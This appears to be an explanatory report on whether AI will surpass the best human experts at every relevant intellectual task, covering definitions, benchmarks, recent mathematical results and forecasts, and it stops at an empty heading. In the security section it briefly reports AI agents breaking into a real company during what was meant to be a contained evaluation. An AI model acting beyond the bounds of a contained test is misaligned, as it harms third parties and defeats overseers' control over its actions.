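# Will AI surpass the best human experts at every relevant intellectual task, and what could prevent it?

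## What would it mean for AI to surpass the best human experts at everything relevant?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do intellectual work, such as proving theorems, writing software or diagnosing disease. These systems already outperform every human in a few narrow areas. Chess programs such as Stockfish play better than any grandmaster, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence better than the best scientists can. Many researchers expect AI to eventually surpass the best humans in every important intellectual field, and think only a shock large enough to halt AI development could prevent it.

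In this report, general superiority means that AI systems do better than the best human experts at every relevant intellectual task. A relevant intellectual task is work that people do by thinking, communicating or using a computer, and whose result matters to science, the economy or government. Designing a drug trial and drafting a statute both count. Laying bricks doesn't count because it is physical, and winning a pub quiz doesn't because its result doesn't matter to any of those three areas. Almost every word in the definition of general superiority can be read in more than one way, and some readings are much harder to satisfy than others.

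### Which humans, and which tasks

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Nobody is the best at everything, so such a machine would have to far outperform the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) narrowed the scope slightly. He used "superintelligence" for an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in "practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. People usually use the word in a similar sense today, to mean AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual fields.

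Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most or all intellectual tasks, is a lower bar, though writers disagree about which humans and how many tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", grades systems by percentile instead of setting a single threshold: "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than 100% of humans. It would compare a system's written English only with that of adults who are fluent in English, so even the 50th percentile is well above the average person.

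Surveys of researchers use their own term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and its definition varies between surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as a machine that could do the work of most professions no worse than a "typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to specify "most" as well. Their follow-up question asked about machines that greatly surpass *every* human, but still only in most professions. That is a weaker standard than the definition of superintelligence the paper quotes from Bostrom's 2014 book, which covers "virtually all domains".

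*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and perhaps does so ten times faster. General superiority requires much less. The system must surpass the best living experts in each field, working as they normally do, which may mean one person in pure mathematics and means a team in drug development. A system could narrowly surpass these experts in every field and still not be a superintelligence, because it would not *greatly* exceed any of them.

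The choice of tasks is at least as slippery as the choice of humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the point that people can enlarge or narrow the task set after the fact, and that the party claiming success is often the one choosing it. "Relevant" is open to the same abuse: a defender of the claim can declare any task that AI fails to be irrelevant, and a critic can always think up one more. The only real protection is to fix the list before anyone runs the comparison. (Some tasks, such as giving evidence as a human witness, are a special case, because who performs them is part of what they are.)

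### Cost, collections, and help from people

General superiority refers to capability, so an AI system that can do a week of a top chemist's work has surpassed the chemist even if the computing costs a thousand times the chemist's salary. The price gap may also be temporary. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. At that rate, a thousandfold cost disadvantage would disappear in about five years. If the trend slows, the best systems might remain very expensive and little used for much longer.

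The AI also does not have to be a single program. Bostrom allowed a superintelligence to be an ensemble of networked computers, and Genewein and colleagues count millions of copies running in parallel as one system. A collection of specialised programs, such as AlphaFold for proteins and Stockfish for chess, would technically satisfy the claim if it covered every task, but it never does, because science and business keep producing tasks for which nobody has yet trained a program. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as a precondition of generality. A collection can therefore count, provided that it includes something able to learn unfamiliar work and that no human expert has to decide which program to use.

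Capability also differs from deployment, or actual use. Morris and colleagues argue that a system which demonstrably can do the work should qualify even if law, ethics or habit keeps it out of the workplace. If a hospital refused for years to let a machine diagnose unsupervised, that would be weak evidence that the machine diagnoses worse than doctors. A system already in use can also perform below its capability. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" for the quality of its pictures but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work.

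*What will be left for us to work on?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, contrasts AI as an "amplifying technology", which makes skilled people more productive, with AI as one that replaces them. AI that surpasses experts at every task could still be either. An expert who is worse than the AI at every task could still catch some of its mistakes, so the two together could do better than the AI alone. Genewein and colleagues considered, but set aside, a stricter definition of superintelligence that requires a system to score virtually the same with or without help from a large group of people.

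The comparison also depends on which tools the human experts may use. Genewein and colleagues observe that experts allowed to use any tool could in principle match a superintelligence by first building one. The sensible baseline for general superiority is therefore the best experts using their ordinary software, but no AI comparable to the one being evaluated.

### One imagined system under eight definitions

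To illustrate these differences, suppose a system with no body beats the best human experts by a wide margin at 95 of 100 relevant intellectual tasks. It learns a new skill quickly within one job but retains almost nothing from one month to the next. The other five tasks, which include running a research group and negotiating a treaty over a year, depend on that retention, and the system does worse at them than an ordinary professional.

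| Definition | Whom it must match or beat | On how much | The imagined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Meets it |
| AGI (*A Definition of AGI*) | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | Probably fails, on memory |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Typical human | Most professions | Doubtful |
| "Superhuman" general AI (Morris and colleagues) | Every human | A very high share of tasks, probably below 100% | Depends on the share |
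| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Best human brains, by far | Practically every field | Fails, on social skills |
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Any human, by far | All intellectual activities | Fails |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts | Virtually all tasks | Fails |
| General superiority | Best experts in each field | Every relevant intellectual task | Fails |

The entry for HLMI is doubtful because of the word "professions". A profession is a bundle of tasks, and many professions include some manual work, so a system that excels at 95 intellectual tasks could still be unable to do the whole job of a surgeon or an electrician. The same system could therefore do worse than a "typical human" in some occupations and far better than Nobel laureates in others.

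This lopsidedness is plausible. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes current AI models as expert at many hard tasks and poor at some that most people find simple. Such uneven capability causes problems for any definition that treats generality as yes-or-no. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the Levels of AGI scheme for sorting systems into only "narrow" and "general" (as reported in *Defining AI Agents*, 2026), and they proposed five degrees of breadth instead.

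### How much the word "every" adds

Most of the difficulty of the claim sits in one word. Suppose that by some date AI has a 99% chance of surpassing the best experts at any given task, that there are 100 relevant tasks, and that the outcomes are independent, so that success at one tells us nothing about the others. The chance of superiority at all of them is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

or about 37%. To get the overall chance up to 90%, each task would need a chance of about 99.9%. With 1,000 tasks at 99% each, the overall chance falls below one in 20,000.

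That last figure is suspect because splitting each task into ten smaller ones cuts the calculated chance of success to almost zero without changing anything in the world. The problem is the assumption that success on one task is independent of success on the others. One general-purpose model may write code, read contracts and plan experiments, so cheaper chips or a better training method can improve all three at once, and an obstacle to progress can hold back all three.

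The same calculation gives a different result if the failures share a cause. Suppose there is a 95% chance that progress continues broadly, in which case AI has a 99.99% chance of winning each task, and a 5% chance of a general stall, in which case it has about an 80% chance of winning each. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of winning any given task is still 99%, but the chance of winning all 100 is now about 94%. This is because the failures are concentrated in the stalled case, where AI loses about twenty tasks at once, and losing twenty rules out winning every task just as losing one does.

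So a 99% chance of success at each task is compatible with an overall chance of anywhere from 37% to 99%, depending on how much of the uncertainty the tasks share. The overall chance could be below 37% if success at some tasks came at the expense of others. Uneven capability suggests that the tasks do not share all of their uncertainty. However much they share, the chance that AI surpasses the best experts at every task cannot exceed its chance at the hardest one. If AI has only a 50% chance at one relevant task, its overall chance is at most 50%.

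### What the measurements measure

Researchers compare AI with people mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score means little by itself, so testers add a human baseline, the score that a group of people obtained on the same tasks. The comparison therefore depends on who those people were. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the relevant domains average about 70%. A system that scores 80% has beaten the average expert in that sample, but we can't tell from this how it would compare with the best one.

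Baselines are often worse than this. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point to small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, to humans and models sitting different versions of a test, and to missing estimates of uncertainty. They propose placing every question on a scale tied to the whole world's population. If a fraction $p$ of all people would answer correctly, the question's level is

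$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

where the base $B$ sets how much rarer success becomes with each step. With a base of 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and one in 100,000 at level 5, where their scale stops distinguishing. One in 100,000 sounds exclusive, but it is still some 80,000 people worldwide. Measuring AI against the single best person in a field means working far out in the tail, where there is hardly any human data.

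Another measure of AI ability is the time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI system attempt the same tasks. The system's success rate generally falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to that decline and finds the task length at which the system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A time horizon of eight hours therefore means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. It does not mean that the system works for eight hours or that it outperforms the person. Romero and colleagues consider the method an improvement on raw benchmark scores because anyone can understand hours of human work, but they add that its human sample is narrow and that it does not cover the full variety of cognitive tasks.

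### Possible, going to happen, and soon

Arguments about whether AI will surpass the best human experts often merge three claims. The weakest is that this is possible, meaning that nothing in nature or logic rules it out. A stronger claim is that it will happen, which also requires people to keep building better systems and to have the money, chips and ideas to do so. The strongest is that it will happen soon. Each claim implies the one before it, so it would be inconsistent to give "soon" a higher probability than "possible".

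Evidence that AI could surpass the best human experts does not establish that it will, or when. Genewein and colleagues discuss AIXI, a mathematical ideal of intelligence that no computer can run and that real systems can only approximate. It gives some reason to think that human ability is not a natural maximum, but it cannot show that anybody will build a machine that exceeds it. Many apparent disagreements are only about timing. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who considers today's systems nowhere near humans' general capabilities, and cites Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who expects AI to need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively. Neither remark rules out that AI could eventually surpass human experts.

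The claim also applies only if no dislocating event intervenes, meaning a shock, such as a war between great powers, large enough to break the supply chains, funding or institutions on which AI development depends. Müller and Bostrom similarly asked survey respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and an earlier survey by Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that no global catastrophe halts progress. The answers are therefore conditional on those assumptions. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 90% chance by some year without a major disruption, and a 30% chance by the same year with one. If they see a 20% chance that a disruption comes first, their overall forecast is 78%.

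But the proviso in the claim implies more than the one in the surveys. Müller and Bostrom only set disruption aside so they could ask about everything else. Whoever says that AI will reach general superiority *unless* a dislocating event intervenes is saying that nothing else could prevent it. That claim is false if a relevant task is beyond any machine, if progress stops without such an event because money or ideas run short, or if governments and companies decide to stop and keep to that decision.

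## How do today's systems compare with the best human experts?

AI has come closest to surpassing the best human experts in mathematics, and may already have done so in parts of the field. The evidence is weaker for software, security and office work, and in one of the few direct tests of open-ended research, the experts rejected what the AI produced. These differences are partly due to the systems' abilities and partly due to how they are measured. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but evaluations in most other fields depend on ageing test sets, small samples of professionals or the opinions of a few reviewers.

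### Mathematics problems with known answers

In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the contestants' time limit, enough for a gold medal. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, give this result more weight than most because the grading was official and the problems were new. But the contestants are gifted school pupils who have hours for a problem that somebody has already solved, while professional mathematicians spend months or years on one question.

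FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems from the institute Epoch AI, is much harder. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best systems. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These corrections could explain some of the increase, but hardly most of it.

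Probably no living mathematician could solve 97.6% of these problems, because they span more specialities than anyone has mastered. Yet every problem has an author who knew the answer. So Astra has more breadth than any single mathematician, but the score doesn't show whether it is better at number theory than the best number theorist.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems are a harder test, because every expert who has tried to solve them has failed. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the refutation the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and reported that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

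OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In November, mathematicians were still working out which were correct and which mattered.

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, or whether some tiny part of the fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time (a "singularity"). In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found such a singularity. Quanta Magazine reported that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced rival work 12 hours earlier. The rival work also used AI, but its basic idea came from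 the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing singularities in fluids that an outside force keeps pushing.

Accounts differ on how much OpenAI achieved. Understanding AI treats the problem as solved. Business Today, drawing on The Guardian, says OpenAI claims to have solved part of it, in an effort that involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, an opinion piece from November, left open whether the result would survive scrutiny.

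On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper with a stronger claim, that a fluid can develop a singularity without any outside force. This proof also needs more checking. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reported that it depends on a numerical certificate the two had not yet released. Nobody outside the team had reported confirming that their computer code states the actual Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes work is therefore weaker evidence of AI's ability than the result Alpöge announced on the same day.

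### The Riemann hypothesis

That result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for 167 years perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers $s$ is the infinite sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. This matters because the zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, the hypothesis is equivalent to saying that a standard estimate, $\mathrm{Li}(x)$, is never off by more than about the square root of $x$:

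$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

for some constant $C$. Up to one million there are 78,498 primes, and the estimate misses by about 130.

Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the axioms or earlier steps. So it doesn't matter how many wrong turns an AI took or how confident it sounded, as long as the final version passes.

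One day later the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, endorsed a joint statement certifying the proof. The checking had two parts:

- **The statement.** Lean only confirms that code proves whatever theorem stands at the top of the file, so a proof can pass and still be a proof of the wrong thing. The checkers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that Mathlib already contained, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.
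- **The proof.** They ran it through Lean's official kernel and several others. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers worked from an inert export of the proof, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere.

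Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that kernels in different programming languages are useful because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile and that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though not for all the wider families that mathematicians care about. Hindustan Times wrote a few days later that no outsider had reported checking the theorem's statement, but the joint statement explicitly certifies both the theorem's statement and its proof. The proof could now be wrong only if several independent checkers shared an unnoticed error.

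Human understanding lags well behind the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, the company's AI model, cut the proof's code by 99.6%, to 76,000 lines. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the core argument in 15 steps, and that other projects produced expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on those two expositions, and no independent human reviewer had gone through them completely by the start of December. Axiom Math announced an extension of the proof to further zeta functions on 29 November, but this also awaited confirmation because the three outside assumptions it rests on still had to be checked against the published theorems. The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require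 publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### What Claude did and what Alpöge did

Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. By his own account, he chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

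Roughly, the argument constructs mathematical objects that are divisible by very large numbers and yet limited in size. These properties conflict, just as no positive whole number divisible by 1,000 can be smaller than 1,000. If the primes strayed too far from Riemann's estimate, the objects would be more divisible than their size allows. Each link in the chain adds to the divisibility, but the errors grow faster than the gain, so the argument fails if the chain is too long or too short. Choosing a length that balances the gain against the errors produces the square root in the bound.

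The pair certainly surpassed the best human experts if the standard is everyone who had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. A more direct comparison is with Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. His draft of about 900 pages, which takes a different route, became public on the same day. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered the draft credible and free of major gaps, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, though Masullo himself said it was unfit for submission. If his proof holds up, a human could also prove the hypothesis without AI, but needed about a hundred times as long as the pair.

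It is harder to say what Claude could have done without Alpöge. Anthropic reports that Claude had earlier failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, although the attempt led to a new result about the zeta function. That suggests Alpöge's guidance mattered, but Claude may have improved in between. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge did not say which version he used for the proof. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. To be generally superior to experts, an AI would have to succeed without human guidance, or at least with guidance that a non-expert could give.

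Besides establishing that things are true, mathematicians explain proofs and see which ideas in them will be useful elsewhere. These are relevant intellectual tasks too, and the November release did them poorly by any expert's standard. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express quotes Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who acknowledged the progress but said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". But AI also helped shorten the proof within five days and write the expositions, so the gap may not last.

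It is unclear how original the AI proofs are. In October one of OpenAI's models proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone to it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that the proof mostly used ideas that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together". An AI could surpass the experts at a great many problems without inventing anything fundamentally new if it could combine a field's existing knowledge better than any person in it.

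### Software and professional work

Software is checked with automated tests, which are weaker than the checks available in mathematics. A program can pass its tests and still be bad, and a test can reject a program that works. SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix real faults in public software projects, has both problems. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models had memorised some of the projects. Given only a description of the fault, the models named the faulty file far more often for projects in the benchmark than for others. OpenAI then audited 138 problems that models often failed in the "Verified" version of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Both high and low scores on this benchmark are therefore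 weak evidence of how AI compares with the best engineers.

The Riemann code compiled without errors, which is impressive for 17 million lines. But Alpöge conceded that it was "full of garbage", and a version less than 0.5% as long proves the same five theorems. Colleagues would criticize a senior engineer for delivering a program with that much unnecessary code.

Margondai and colleagues collected several comparisons between AI and professionals, mostly using models from 2024 and 2025. These comparisons are useful mainly for showing how much the results depend on who the humans were and what they were allowed to do.

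| Test | Human comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, doctoral-level science questions | Specialists in the field, who averaged 65% | Best AI 39% in 2023, about 88% by December 2024 | The average of the sample, not its best member |
| 304 difficult diagnostic cases | 21 physicians, who averaged 20% | AI 80–85.5% | Generalists without search engines or colleagues |
| GDPval, 1,320 work products from 44 occupations | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Graders rated the best AI as good or better in just under half | Graders often disagreed with one another |
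| RE-Bench, engineering for AI research | Human experts with the same time limit | AI about four times higher given 2 hours, humans about twice as high given 32 hours | Models at least a year and a half old |

The physicians' low score of 20% does not show how AI compares with the best human experts "working as they normally do." The cases came from a medical journal that selects them for being extraordinarily hard, and a doctor facing one in real life would look things up and phone a specialist. The humans in GDPval were more representative, and they still won most of the comparisons in 2025, though the AI score had roughly tripled from one generation of models to the next.

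### Security and computer use

In cyber security, there is plenty of evidence that AI is dangerous but much less on how it compares with the best human experts. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Companies set such levels by the harm a model could do, so a model can reach one without outperforming the best human specialists. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during what should have been a contained security evaluation. This is in one way better evidence than a practice exercise, because a real company was defending itself. But the break-in involved only one target, and nobody gave the best human attackers the same task for comparison.

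For ordinary computer use, the human comparison is usually an office worker. TheAgentCompany simulates a small software firm and gives agents 175 tasks that involve browsing, coding and writing to simulated colleagues. The best agents in the study that Margondai and colleagues cite finished about 30% without help. In Vending-Bench, a simulation of a simple long-running business, every model sometimes fell into a loop of mistakes and never recovered. Set against a gold medal in mathematics, these failures clearly show uneven capability. But the models in both studies are old by the standards of this field, so the results don't show how poorly the newest systems do routine work. Margondai and colleagues note that the human advantage has been shrinking on OSWorld, another test of computer use.

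### Time horizons, and why they stopped working

METR's time horizons are meant to measure this ability to keep going. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 214 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 one of 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

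METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To fit its curve of success rate against task length, METR needs tasks that a system often fails. If a system succeeds at nearly everything and the test contains few longer tasks, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move the estimate by many hours. To measure such systems reliably, METR would have to build longer tasks and pay skilled people to spend days on each.

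A 50% horizon also says little about dependable work. Suppose that a system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, a model that the philosopher Toby Ord fitted to METR's data. With a 50% horizon of $h$ hours, its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is then

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

For $h = 16$, the success rate is 80% on tasks of about 5 hours and 99% on tasks of about 14 minutes. Margondai and colleagues give a somewhat shorter 80% horizon, roughly a quarter of the 50% one. The exact figures depend on the model, and the 99% figure is a particularly long extrapolation. But a firm that wants a system to handle its accounts unsupervised needs a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%, and a top human accountant sustains that rate for weeks at a time.

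### Open-ended research

Research is harder to grade than these tasks, since part of the job is deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) ran two case studies in which they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have picked up the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

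One strength of this comparison is that the judges had answered the same questions themselves. But it covers only two cases, authors may be hard on work that competes with their own, and Anthropic has released stronger models since July. Even so, the pattern fits the Riemann case well. AI did an enormous amount of technical work in both, but in the Riemann case it also had a first-rate expert who had chosen the direction and a computer that could confirm the answer, which the agents in the NeurIPS cases lacked.

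### A scale with people on it

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried in March 2026 to put AI and human experts on one scale. gentic.news' *AI Now Surpasses Human Experts in Technical Domains, Study Finds* (2026) summarises the method. It starts from the "Rosetta Stone" framework of researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which estimates a capability $C$ for every AI model and a difficulty $D$ for every benchmark, so that one can compare models that never took the same test. The expected score $s$ is

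$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $a$ is how sharply a particular benchmark separates strong from weak. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The resulting numbers mean nothing to most people, so the Lab added human scores, from crowd workers up to specialists with doctorates and top performers. In effect this treats each group of people as one more model. If experts average 88% on a benchmark with $D = 1$ and $a = 2$, for instance, they sit at about $C = 2$.

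On this scale, the best AI passed the average human in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the domain expert in 2025. The Lab projects that AI will reach the level of top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

The Lab restricted its analysis to technical and scientific benchmarks, where it had the best human data, so the projection does not cover negotiation, management or most of what a government does. It also told readers to treat the date with skepticism. Some benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, which breaks the assumption that a single number can describe ability. The Lab therefore ran its analysis with and without those benchmarks.

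The line for top performers is probably the least reliable part. Few of them have taken these tests, and near the top of a benchmark small differences in score become large differences in $C$. In the example above, going from 50% to 53% correct raises $C$ by 0.06, while going from 95% to 98% raises it by almost 0.5. A ten-month interval seems narrow given these problems. It presumably describes when a steady trend would cross a fixed line, and leaves out much of the uncertainty about whether the trend will stay steady and whether the line is in the right place.

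### Is intelligence still what AI lacks?

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a much bolder conclusion from the Riemann proof. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes his view that the remaining obstacles to AI greatly surpassing humanity in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than intelligence. By plumbing he seems to mean the infrastructure that connects a model to the tools and information it needs.

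According to Wang, OpenAI's o3 began to solve the hardest problems of a well-known American mathematics competition in December 2024. Those problems demand more raw intellect than most engineers or business people ever need at work, yet o3 could not do their jobs because it lacked domain knowledge, context and practical execution. Two years of work on these deficits produced systems that are good at coding and cyber security. Wang adds that the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem humanity has devised, and that AI research is surely easier. He concludes that once developers fill in the remaining gaps, AI should vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field, including AI research.

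One result supports his point about the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The change in software took the same model from well below the human level to matching it. This result also undermines part of the case for lasting human advantages. In July, Margondai and colleagues had listed novel problems among the areas where people are decisively ahead, citing AI scores under 5% on an earlier ARC test.

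Wang's argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to everything else. It assumes that intelligence is one quantity, so that whoever has enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis has enough for any easier task. Understanding AI considers the possibility that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that AI could prove the hardest theorems while struggling to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because Lean, a proof checker, can automatically reject thousands of wrong attempts. Margondai and colleagues report that language models tend to state 80–100% confidence whether or not they are right. That hardly matters when a proof checker can catch the errors, but it matters a great deal to a doctor or a diplomat who has to act on the answer.

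Wang's wording also makes the gaps sound smaller than they are. An AI that lacks the know-how to run a clinical trial runs it worse than an expert does, whatever that know-how is called. And experiments take time that intelligence can't entirely eliminate, because cells grow and patients recover at their own pace.

The underlying disagreement is probably about know-how, which people acquire on the job, often from a few examples and without forgetting what they knew before. Margondai and colleagues list this way of learning among the abilities AI lacks. Language models train on at least a thousand times as many words as a child meets by the age of 13, and they tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones in sequence. If developers can supply each field's know-how by collecting data and training on it, as they did for coding, then closing Wang's remaining gaps will mostly take effort and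 money. But if some fields can only be learned by working in them for years, AI will first need a way of learning that it doesn't yet have.

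## Why expect progress to end in superiority at every task?

Today's systems still do some relevant tasks badly, so test scores alone can't show that AI will surpass the best experts at all of them. People who expect this usually rely on a general argument about brains and machines, which is decades older than the current systems. It has five premises:

1. Human intellect is the work of a physical system, mainly the brain.
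2. A machine can match anything intellectual that this system does.
3. Nothing fixes the limit of performance at the human level, at any relevant task.
4. People will keep having the means and the reasons to improve their machines.
5. Nothing else, such as a war or a ban, stops them first.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, general superiority is possible. For it to happen, premises 4 and 5 must also be true. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that general superiority is possible at about 73% ($0.9^3$) and the chance that it will happen at about 59% ($0.9^5$). None of the premises specifies when it would happen.

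The philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known careful version of this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems.

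General superiority is closest to AI+, so it doesn't depend on the most disputed step, the one to AI++. But AI+ refers to overall intelligence, and a system could be more intelligent overall than any person and still do worse than a specialist at some task.

### Can a machine do what a brain does?

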